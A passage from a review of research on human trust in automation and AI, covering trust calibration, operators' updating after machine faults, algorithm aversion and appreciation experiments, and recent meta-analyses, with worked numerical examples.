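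reliance loss = (86 − 82) / 6 ≈ 0.67

discrimination loss = (82 − 79) / 6 = 0.5

Together they exceed 1 because she did worse than she would have done by following the program every time.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, and each time it changed the interpretation of the results. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all their loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so making them more sceptical in general would not have addressed the main problem.

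In an earlier hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI doing better together. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were about as accurate as those who saw it at once, but in the reanalysis, the group that answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

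The ideal decision-maker's score is the weak point of the method. When every case is different, as with written questions, no one can observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the recorded outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them. This hindsight makes people's discrimination look worse than it was, though they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together. The method also requires a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover an operator who hears estimates of 40 and 60 and settles on 50. It does not show whether someone chose badly because she misjudged the AI or herself.

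### Is calibration the right thing to measure?

Some researchers doubt that better measures will be enough. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, remark that studies distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a system is and recording how often people follow it. Such a study can't show whether an operator followed the system because she trusted it or because she had no time to do anything else. This criticism of current practice is fair, but it is a reason to measure trust and reliance separately. The hotel-review experiment did so and found that one changed while the other did not.

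Benk and Sokol's main objection is that calibration makes sense in "small worlds", where the options, the goals and the standard of correctness are settled in advance, but researchers have carried it over to "large worlds", where part of the difficulty is working out what the question is. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She follows it, finds no trees to shelter her, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was warranted, but the length of the path was not what mattered most. Perhaps she should have waited or turned back. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Without one, rates such as relative AI reliance cannot be calculated.

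One reply is that the problem needs a better formal treatment, such as Guo and colleagues'. Benk and Sokol answer that the decision-theoretic method works only once somebody has defined the problem, and the method's need for a known payoff supports their point. But Lee and See's framework can describe the hiker's mistake. She had good reason to trust the tool on distance but no reason to trust it on safety in a storm, so her trust lacked specificity. Benk and Sokol also accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and much of operators' work, such as finding tumours or faults, is well defined.

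A different criticism is that calibration treats the machine as fixed and adjusts only the person. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, by Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the John Lee of Lee and See), argues that capable, interactive AI no longer fits the older model of a machine doing a well-defined task under a human supervisor. In 2023, Chiou helped set out a relational approach to trust, in which designers aim to support a continuing process of trusting by making machines that respond to their users. Suppose a ship's officer rejects a proposed route because of ice. A calibration study would assess whether she was right to reject it. On the relational view, it also matters whether the system takes the ice into account in its next proposal, and whether officer and system recover together when conditions change.

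Common measures would miss most of this. Raees and Papangelis found that studies mostly score single exchanges and seldom let people contest or change the AI's advice. But a system that responds readily to an officer can still be wrong about where the ice is. She might trust it more because it adopted her correction, so someone would still have to check whether its new route was safe and whether she could tell.

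## How does operators' trust change as a system succeeds and fails?

An operator who works with the same machine for months sees it succeed often and fail occasionally. To stay calibrated, she has to revise her trust by the right amount each time, and a single measurement can't show whether she does. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they control a machine's faults and record how people's trust in it and use of it change from trial to trial.

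### The pasteurisation experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments that used it. Operators could run the plant by hand or leave parts of it to three automatic controllers. As they worked, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee introduced some faults that passed quickly and others that continued.

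A fault lowered trust over several trials, not all at once. As Lee and See summarise this research, trust gradually recovered after a passing fault. Under a lasting fault, it kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A simple equation describes this kind of gradual change:

rate of change of trust = (level that current performance supports − present trust) / time constant

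Trust changes fastest just after a system's performance changes, then more slowly as the gap between expected and actual performance closes. A long time constant means trust adjusts slowly. Suppose an operator correctly expects a controller to hold the right temperature 80 per cent of the time. A fault then cuts this to 40 per cent, and in each trial her expectation moves 30 per cent of the way to the controller's current performance.

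| Her expectation (%) | Before | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in trial 1 only | 80 | 68 | 71.6 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| Fault from trial 1 onwards | 80 | 68 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 49.6 | 46.7 |

An operator whose trust adjusts slowly after a fault will undertrust a sound controller for several trials if the fault passes, and overtrust a bad one for just as long if it lasts. Faster adjustment would shorten both errors, but the operator's trust would also drop after every chance failure. Some delay is reasonable, since the operator cannot tell from one bad trial whether the fault will last.

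In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) describe two further experiments with a simulated milk plant. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Whether operators are wrong to lose trust in such cases depends on the fault. A pump that runs roughly today without spoiling any milk may spoil some tomorrow, so a harmless symptom can still be evidence of a later failure. But an operator who cares only about the plant's output has lost trust in automation that still gives her what she needs.

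Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteurisation task and repeated the procedure, at first with 12 male students. Trust again grew with use, and trust lost to a fault came back after a period without errors. Muir and Moray had found that trust rested on faith early on and on dependability and predictability later, but in the replication dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also found that faith was not the best predictor, but the two teams overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

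### Trust compared with self-confidence

Operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted the controller more than their own skill, and manual control when they trusted it less, so trust in the controller alone did not determine whether they used it. This comparison follows the reliance rule, but with the operator's beliefs in place of the true accuracies, so she can make the wrong choice by misjudging either the machine or herself.

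John Lee fitted a time-series model to these choices. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in operators' use of the three controllers, and a further experiment with different faults gave similar results. The model also included each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control, so these percentages overstate what trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. The standing preferences matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

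Other experiments show how self-confidence can distort the comparison. Lee and See describe one by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), in which people were more confident in themselves than in an automated aid that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Lee and See attribute the difference to the drivers' greater self-confidence in the city they knew. The drivers may also have noticed bad routes sooner there, which would justify part of the larger drop.

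Trust seems to relate to delegation differently when the operator believes the other party is human. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let people delegate a pump in a simulated pasteurisation plant either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both when performance declined, but it was more closely related to delegation when people knew they were dealing with a machine.

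### Why small differences can last

An operator who distrusts a controller switches it off and so gets no more evidence of how well it performs. Suppose two operators each know that they are right 70 per cent of the time by hand, and a controller is right 85 per cent of the time. One operator initially expects it to be right 72 per cent of the time and the other expects 68. The first uses the controller, sees it do better than she expected and raises her estimate towards 85. The second works by hand, learns nothing about the controller and still expects 68 per cent a year later. The four-point difference in their initial estimates has led to a lasting difference in whether they use the controller, and only the first operator's trust is calibrated.

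Lee and See suggest that such feedback may explain why people often settle on fully automatic or fully manual control, and why individuals differ so much. It may also explain why early experience has a lasting effect. In research by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998), people whose system started out unreliable still trusted and used it less after it improved. The simple equation above can't produce that result because the influence of its starting point fades.

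The strength of the feedback depends on whether operators can watch a system without relying on it. A soldier can see the possible targets a program highlights on her screen even if she doesn't act on them, so she can notice when the program improves. But an operator who has taken over a pump from its automatic controller can no longer see how well the controller performs. Lee and See offer this as one reason trust did not fully recover in the early pasteurisation research even after the automation became more reliable.

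Trust that is too high can also persist because it leads operators to check the system less. In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and John Lee found that operators checked controllers more often when they didn't trust them. An operator who rarely checks will miss some of the faults that ought to lower her trust.

### False alarms and misses

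Warning systems make two kinds of error, and operators need to respond to them differently. Joachim Meyer (2001) distinguished compliance from reliance, using "reliance" in a narrower sense than usual. An operator complies when she acts because a system signals a problem, and relies when she carries on because the system indicates that all is well. Meyer found that people were more cautious with systems that signal hazards than with systems that confirm normal operation.

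An operator should trust a system's alarms less after a false alarm and its silence less after a miss. In the earlier trap example, beetles were rare, so a well-calibrated operator would expect most of the detector's alarms to be false but still trust its silence. If she instead has a single level of trust in the detector, false alarms will also make her doubt its silence, and she will waste time inspecting clean traps that it did not flag.

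She will also notice far more false alarms than misses, because the detector gives 99 false alarms for every beetle it misses and she may never learn of some misses. Lee and See report that people respond to warnings more slowly once false alarms have occurred. For the beetle detector, a slow response may be worse than the false alarms themselves, since a missed beetle does far more harm than a needless search.

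### Is there a reliability below which an aid is useless?

Trust generally falls as reliability falls, and Lee and See cite some evidence that it drops steeply below a certain point. Three studies put that point at 90, 70 and 60 per cent. Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust, because trust also depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on the operator's expectations.

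The level of accuracy at which people lose trust in an aid may differ from the level at which it starts to do harm. Suppose an operator follows an aid in some share of cases but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Her final accuracy is then a weighted average of her own and the aid's. An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time will raise her accuracy if she would be right 60 per cent of the time alone, and lower it if she would be right 80 per cent of the time.

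The threshold is lower for an operator who can tell which cases the aid is likely to get right. Suppose she alone is right on 80 per cent of both clear and blurred images, while the same aid is right on 95 per cent of clear images and 45 per cent of blurred ones. With equal numbers of each, the aid still averages 70 per cent, but if she follows it only on the clear images, she will be right 87.5 per cent of the time. Time also affects the threshold, because an aid can slow her down even if it never changes her answer. A threshold that is right for one task and one group of people could therefore be wrong for others.

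### When distrust spreads

In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust in one function of an automatic component lowered trust in another function of the same component. The distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant, or to other systems. John Lee and Moray also found that a fault in one controller did not change operators' trust in similar but independent controllers.

When a fault in one component leads operators to distrust others that work properly, their trust lacks specificity. Distrust that spreads within a component is easier to defend. If a pump's controller and its display share a sensor, a fault in one is good evidence about the other. The operators in these experiments seem to have distinguished sensibly between the two cases, and the plant's layout helped them because each controller did a visibly separate job.

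A general-purpose AI system has no such visible parts. It may correct grammar well and plan journeys badly, and the user can't see whether the two abilities are related. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines what people infer in this situation. The researchers recruited 240 adults in the United States to work with what appeared to be one AI system on three tasks. They had scripted its answers to be right 30 per cent of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60 per cent at planning a day's travel and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures.

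Each person did ten trials of every task, with the tasks in random order. On each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also stated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover of trust from one task to the next as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That standard seems too strict. A person who has just watched an AI get seven in ten answers wrong has learned something about whoever built it, and may have little other evidence to use. Carryover becomes a problem if it persists after the person has better evidence about the new task.

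Part of the correlation could also reflect personality, since optimistic people may give high estimates on every task. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started with estimates about 8 points higher. But optimism can't explain why the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's first estimate on the next, because the order of tasks was random. That relationship appeared only when the analysis left out people's own stated beliefs. It remains unclear whether accuracy was the cause, because each accuracy level was used in only one task, and an hour of pictures may leave people in a better mood than an hour of grammar.

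### How quickly people change their minds about an AI

Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared people's revisions with Bayes' rule, which gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. That change depends on how firmly someone held the belief beforehand. To gauge how firmly participants held theirs, they asked them at the start of each task how their estimate would change if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

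Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70 per cent of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen four answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate by 70 / (4 + 1) = 14 points, to 56. The participants lowered their estimates only about half as much as the rule requires, which would leave her at about 63. If she kept updating at that rate and three of the first ten answers were right, her estimate would fall to about 55 per cent, compared with 41 under Bayes' rule. She would still overtrust the system if it is right 30 per cent of the time.

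This slow revision seems to conflict with the finding that any sign of incompetence lowers trust, and with Berkeley Dietvorst's experiments, in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err. But the measures differ. A person's stated probability can change too little even as their feeling of trust changes a great deal or they stop using the system. If their estimate of the system's reliability is already close to their confidence in themselves, even half the justified change can lead them to work alone.

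People's choices about when to delegate support that reading. When the analysis included both ratings, a 10-point rise in a person's rating of the AI raised the odds that they would delegate by about 21 per cent, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14 per cent. The two effects were opposite and fairly close in strength, much as they were in the pasteurisation plant more than thirty years earlier.

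*AI, Take the Wheel* followed 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and drafted partners from 16 AI agents. During one part of each game, a player or an AI could interrupt a question to answer it, but the team lost points and its chance to answer if the interruption was wrong. Teams could mute an AI, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of that game. One AI interrupted after a few words about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

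Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. Those eight achieved 79 per cent of the gain that a team knowing every answer in advance would have made. Compared with that ideal, teams muted too late in 73 per cent of cases and too early in 18 per cent. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, in games of twenty questions. Overtrust was therefore more common than premature abandonment, but it was briefer.

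It is harsh to call many of these decisions "too late". A real team has no reason to mute an AI until it has seen the AI fail, so some of the delay is unavoidable. The game avoided one problem with the pump controller, because teams still saw a muted AI's suggestions in the other part of the game, where they discussed answers before committing.

Teams' judgement in that part improved as the tournament went on. When their two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 75.0 per cent later. This suggests that people can learn to tell good AI answers from bad ones when they get quick, clear feedback. But the question themes changed between rounds, and teams were not randomly assigned different amounts of practice, so experience may not explain all of the improvement.

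### Does repairing trust restore calibration?

The best-supported way to restore trust in these experiments is for the machine to work without errors for a while. If an engineer has replaced a broken sensor, an operator whose trust returns to its old level is well calibrated, but if the fault is intermittent and nobody has fixed it, she is overtrusting the machine again.

A run without failures is often poor evidence that a fault has been fixed. Suppose a controller fails in one trial in 50. After a failure, it has about a two-thirds chance of completing the next 20 trials without another, even if nobody has repaired it (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). An operator who takes those 20 trials as proof that the fault is gone may be mistaking luck for a repair. Operators may also miss failures during the run, because they check less as their trust returns.

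Understanding the fault gives operators a better basis for renewed trust. In the pasteurisation research, operators regained trust in a controller with a lasting fault once they had learned to compensate for it. The operator and controller together now performed better, even though the controller itself had not improved. Operators could also trust it selectively, leaving it alone in some conditions and correcting it in others.

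A trust rating would look the same in all these cases, so it can't show whether a repair has restored calibration. What people are told about a system can restore their earlier behaviour without making their trust accurate. Lee and See describe research by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which false alarms slowed people's responses to a warning system. Gossip that the system gave fewer false alarms than it really did counteracted this slowing by giving people a false belief about the system.

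## Why do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, and how general is this?

An operator can lose trust in a machine that is still better at the task than she is. Psychologists have argued about this since 1954, when Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts about a patient or prisoner in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. Meehl reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that the formulas had an average advantage of about 10 per cent.

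Many professionals continued to trust their own judgement. In a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31 per cent used formulas to make clinical predictions. The usual explanation was that people dislike algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that for decades this claim was based on anecdotes. When researchers eventually tested it, the results were mixed.

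Algorithm aversion means choosing a human judge over an algorithm that performs better. "Algorithm" here covers any fixed rule or statistical model, including formulas much simpler than modern AI.

### Betting on a model or a person

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) proposed that people will often accept an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, and tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants.

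In Study 1, people in a university laboratory acted as MBA admissions officers. They saw facts about real former applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been as a percentile of the class. The researchers had also built a statistical model that made predictions from the same facts. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. A third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group had no practice.

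Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their pay for the next ten applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, and the choice covered all ten. The other studies varied the task or the alternative to the model:

| Study | Participants | Forecasting task | Alternative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Success of MBA students | One's own forecasts |
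| 2 | 206 | Success of MBA students | One's own forecasts (everyone had seen both) |
| 3a | 410 | Rank of US states by airline passengers | One's own forecasts |
| 3b | 1,036 | Same as Study 3a | One's own forecasts |
| 4 | 354 | Success of MBA students | Another participant's forecasts |

The model forecast more accurately than people in every group of every study. People's average error was 15 to 29 per cent higher than the model's in forecasts about MBA students and 90 to 97 per cent higher in forecasts about airline passengers. Even so, in all four studies that varied whose forecasts people saw before choosing, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Seeing a human's forecasts go wrong did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

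Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 (83 per cent) saw the model do better on average. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was not significant in Study 3a (p = .111), but it was in Study 3b (p = .002), a larger repeat that the researchers ran partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

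In Study 2, people who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles were less likely to choose the model than people who had to come within 5. The easier target made them more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. This fits the pasteurisation experiments, in which operators weighed trust in the controller against self-confidence.

### Did people judge the model too harshly?

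Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people tolerate errors less from an algorithm than from a human. Their own data allow a partly different reading, because in Studies 1 and 4 they also asked how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles. The true figures follow from the pay. Over ten forecasts in Study 1, the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38, so the model was right about 18 per cent of the time and the participants about 14 per cent. (Answering "50" for every student would succeed roughly 11 per cent of the time.)

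| What people had seen | Expected success rate of the model | Expected success rate of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts only | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts only | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

People initially greatly overestimated the model. Those who saw only its forecasts lowered their estimate from 47 per cent to 28 per cent, which was still too high but much closer to the truth, so their trust in the model became better calibrated. However, they had received no feedback on their own forecasts and still expected 33 per cent from themselves. Anyone with those two beliefs would bet on their own forecasts. Overconfidence in those forecasts would explain the choice without any special harshness towards the model.

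This explanation works less well for people who saw both sets of forecasts. On average, they expected the model to beat them by about 5 percentage points, close to its real lead of 4, yet most of them bet on their own forecasts. The average may hide a majority who did not expect the model to win, and the researchers asked for these estimates only after participants had chosen and made their ten paid forecasts. But the confidence ratings also suggest that the model had to seem clearly better before most people would choose it. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

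Fifteen practice forecasts also gave people little evidence about which forecaster was better. If successes are independent, a model that is right 18 per cent of the time will be ahead of a forecaster who is right 14 per cent of the time in only about half of such practice rounds. The model would need about 450 forecasts to be ahead 95 per cent of the time. People who compared the average size of the errors could see its advantage much sooner, but Study 1 did not base payment on average error. A wrong choice cost them about 40 cents.

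The airline studies are harder to explain as a correction of inflated hopes. In Study 3b, the model missed a state's rank by 4.3 places on average. People who had seen no forecasts guessed 5.1, while those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed 6.5. Experience had made this belief less accurate, though Study 3a found no comparable distortion. The same experience improved people's estimates of how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, which fell from 30 to 16 when the correct number was 6.

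An operator needs a record of people's mistakes as well as the machine's. If a hospital circulates every error by its scan-reading software but keeps no similar record for its radiologists, its staff are in the same position as the people who saw only the model's forecasts.

### Letting people adjust the forecasts

In their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; in print 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. They asked participants to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, while others could make limited changes to them if they chose to use the model.

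In the first study, with 288 people, only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 per cent did. A second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest permitted adjustment | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
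|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though a change of 2 can barely improve a forecast that misses by 17.5. They seem to have wanted some say in the result and to have cared little how much they had. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts than people who had to use it unchanged or not at all, because more of them used it.

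The kind of control people have over a model's forecasts affects accuracy even when it makes little difference to how many choose the model. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* includes a study of airline forecasts with 1,040 people. When people could overrule ten of the model's forecasts completely, 77 per cent chose to use it, compared with 47 per cent of those who could change nothing, but the two groups were equally accurate. Some who used the model changed its forecasts by large amounts, which cancelled the accuracy they had gained from it. When people could instead make small adjustments to every forecast, 75 per cent chose the model, and their changes reduced accuracy less.

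A final study, with 818 people, tested whether the benefit of letting people adjust a model's forecasts lasts after they get feedback. In the first round, some people had to use the forecasts as they stood, and others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30 per cent chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Those who had been able to adjust were also more confident in the model than in themselves, while the others were more confident in themselves.

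It is less clear that letting people adjust a model's output improves calibration. In each of these studies the model was better than the participants, so using it more made them more accurate. If being able to make small adjustments makes people equally willing to use a bad model, it will increase misuse as well as reduce disuse. A test would need to give some participants a model worse than their own judgement and see whether they still reject it when they can adjust it.

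The effect may not be specific to algorithms either. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so someone who won't hand a decision to a machine may be just as unwilling to hand it to a colleague.

### A taste for the chance of being exactly right

In nine studies with 4,820 people, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. They offer this as an explanation for why people reject algorithms, and it does not depend on any dislike of machines.

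Someone with this attitude will accept a larger average error for a better chance of an exactly right answer. Suppose that how bad an error feels is the square root of its size. An algorithm always misses by 9, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 otherwise. The human's average error is 10, so the algorithm is more accurate on average. But the algorithm's errors feel like √9 = 3, while the human's feel like 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2 on average, so the human seems the better choice.

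The same attitude makes an algorithm's advantage feel smaller where outcomes are hard to predict. If the algorithm misses by 4 and the person by 9, the felt difference is √9 − √4 = 1. If noise raises the errors to 64 and 69, the algorithm is still ahead by 5, but the felt difference is only √69 − √64, or about 0.3. Even a faint hope of getting the answer exactly right may outweigh such a small difference. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, people in the experiments became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty increased, although the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. They did so even when they recognised that it was more accurate on average.

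Whether this is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. In a contest that only an exact answer can win, people should prefer an erratic forecaster if it is more likely to be exactly right. But for a shop that pays for every unsold item, choosing that forecaster over one with a smaller average error would be a mistake.

This account doesn't explain all of the 2015 results. In Study 3b, every group thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Among people who held that belief, 63 per cent of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. Seeing errors still put some people off when the model offered both a better average and a better chance of perfection. (It is also worth noticing that most of this group chose the model even after seeing it err.)

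Later work by Dietvorst, again described by Chicago Booth, suggests that people often judge an algorithm against their performance goal rather than against the human alternative. Participants stuck with human forecasting, even when they believed the algorithm would do better, if they had learned that it usually fell short of their goal. A hospital that wants to miss no more than one tumour in a hundred might reject software that misses three and keep using radiologists who miss five. The goal may be reasonable, but it doesn't show which of the two available options is better.

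### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found the opposite of aversion, which they named algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people made a numerical estimate, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved further towards it than those who believed it came from people.

Researchers usually measure such movement as the weight a person gives to advice:

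weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 160, hears 180 from an algorithm and settles on 170 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If she heard 180 from a person instead and settled on 166, she would have given the advice a weight of 0.3.

These results are more consistent with the Dietvorst experiments than the names "algorithm appreciation" and "algorithm aversion" suggest. Logg's participants had seen no errors, and most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who regularly made forecasts.

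The type of task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks they saw as subjective than for those they saw as objective. Preferring a friend's advice on jokes may be reasonable, since the friend knows one's sense of humour. Even if it isn't, there is often no correct answer to show that the algorithm is better, and the preference counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense only when there is.

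### What the meta-analyses average

Two meta-analyses from 2025 pool the results of many experiments to compare how well people respond to AI and to humans. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average response to AI and the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive *d* means people responded better to AI on average.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human and whether the task calls for treating someone as an individual. People favoured AI when it seemed more capable and individual treatment seemed unnecessary (*d* = 0.27), and favoured humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a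 randomly chosen response to a human about 58 per cent of the time in the first situation and 36 per cent in the second.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from 136 studies with more than 119,000 participants. They found a small preference for humans (*d* = −0.15), which was slightly weaker in more recent publications. The results varied far more than sampling error would produce, with a quarter below −0.43 and another quarter above 0.26.

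Neither average shows how often people reject an algorithm that would have served them better. In Li and colleagues' data, only 21 of the 287 results came from situations in which people saw the AI as more capable than a human. In the rest, the AI was no better or its relative ability was not specified. Someone who prefers a doctor to a program of unknown accuracy may be showing ordinary caution. Qin and colleagues' figure of −0.50 also includes cases in which people thought the AI was less capable, and they may have been right.

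The features associated with people's responses are more informative than the averages. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Li and colleagues found that acceptance was about 0.48 standard deviations higher when the AI seemed more capable and 0.36 higher when participants had an extra incentive, such as payment for accuracy. It was 0.34 lower when the AI carried out decisions itself rather than only advising. The first two results suggest that people respond to performance when it is visible and matters to them. The third fits the finding that a little control makes an algorithm more acceptable. However, these comparisons are between studies that differed in many ways, so they cannot show cause as a randomised experiment can.

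Both reviews also found signs that people are more favourable to AI in what they say than in what they do. Li and colleagues found a clear difference only after adjusting for other features of the studies. This gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask whether people would accept an AI system.

### Why do the studies give opposite answers?

Studies of algorithm aversion and appreciation often measure different decisions. Suppose a forecaster gives advice a weight of 0.4 when it comes from an algorithm and 0.3 when the same advice comes from a stranger. In an advice experiment, she shows algorithm appreciation. If she must instead use either the algorithm's forecasts or her own for the next ten cases, she chooses her own, because she gives her own judgement a weight of 0.6 and the algorithm's only 0.4. If the algorithm is more accurate, this choice shows algorithm aversion, although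 her opinion of the algorithm has not changed.

The alternative to the algorithm matters just as much. Dilek Önkal and colleagues (2009), also studying advice, found that people gave more weight to human experts than to statistical methods. That is compatible with giving an algorithm more weight than a stranger:

| Experiments | What people decide | Alternative to the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
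| Dietvorst and colleagues | Whose forecasts to use | Oneself or another participant | Fewer choose the algorithm after seeing it err |
| Önkal and colleagues | How far to follow advice | A human expert | More weight to the expert |
| Logg and colleagues | How far to follow advice | Other people | More weight to the algorithm |

Cases of algorithm aversion also differ in what people know about performance. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, separate cases in which an algorithm is known to do better from "softer" ones in which people prefer a human in the abstract, without clear evidence about how well either performs. Preferring the human is plainly a mistake only when someone has good evidence that the algorithm is better and no other reason to prefer the human.

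Algorithm appreciation isn't evidence of good judgement either. Giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's is justified only if the algorithm is more accurate, and a study that presents identical advice under two labels cannot show whether it is. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers would have to vary the algorithm's accuracy and check whether the weight people give its advice changes accordingly.

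### How far does this apply to people at work?

Most of these experiments used students or online workers who had no experience of the task and would never do it again. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys mainly economic experiments from 2020 onwards and finds neither general aversion nor general appreciation. (He discloses that he used an AI tool to search for and summarise the literature, which is a reason to check the original papers on points of detail.)

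In some experiments, unlike Dietvorst's, feedback made people more willing to use an algorithm. Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues (2021) found that aversion decreased in a forecasting task as people learned how they and the algorithm compared. Marie-Pierre Dargnies and colleagues (2026) found that managers often failed to leave hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overestimated their own skill, and that feedback on their own errors made them delegate more. Both results support the interpretation that people in Dietvorst's Study 1 misjudged themselves as well as the model. But feedback may not be enough, since Radosveta Ivanova-Stenzel and Michel Tolksdorf (2024) found that it increased reliance on AI but usually didn't remove the desire for personal control.

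Feedback also has to be clear enough to learn from. Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle (2023) found no general aversion to algorithms when people delegated investments. Investors cared more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them, but they had trouble telling skill from luck and were slow to move to the better algorithm. Anyone who sees only which fund people hold can mistake this slowness for aversion.

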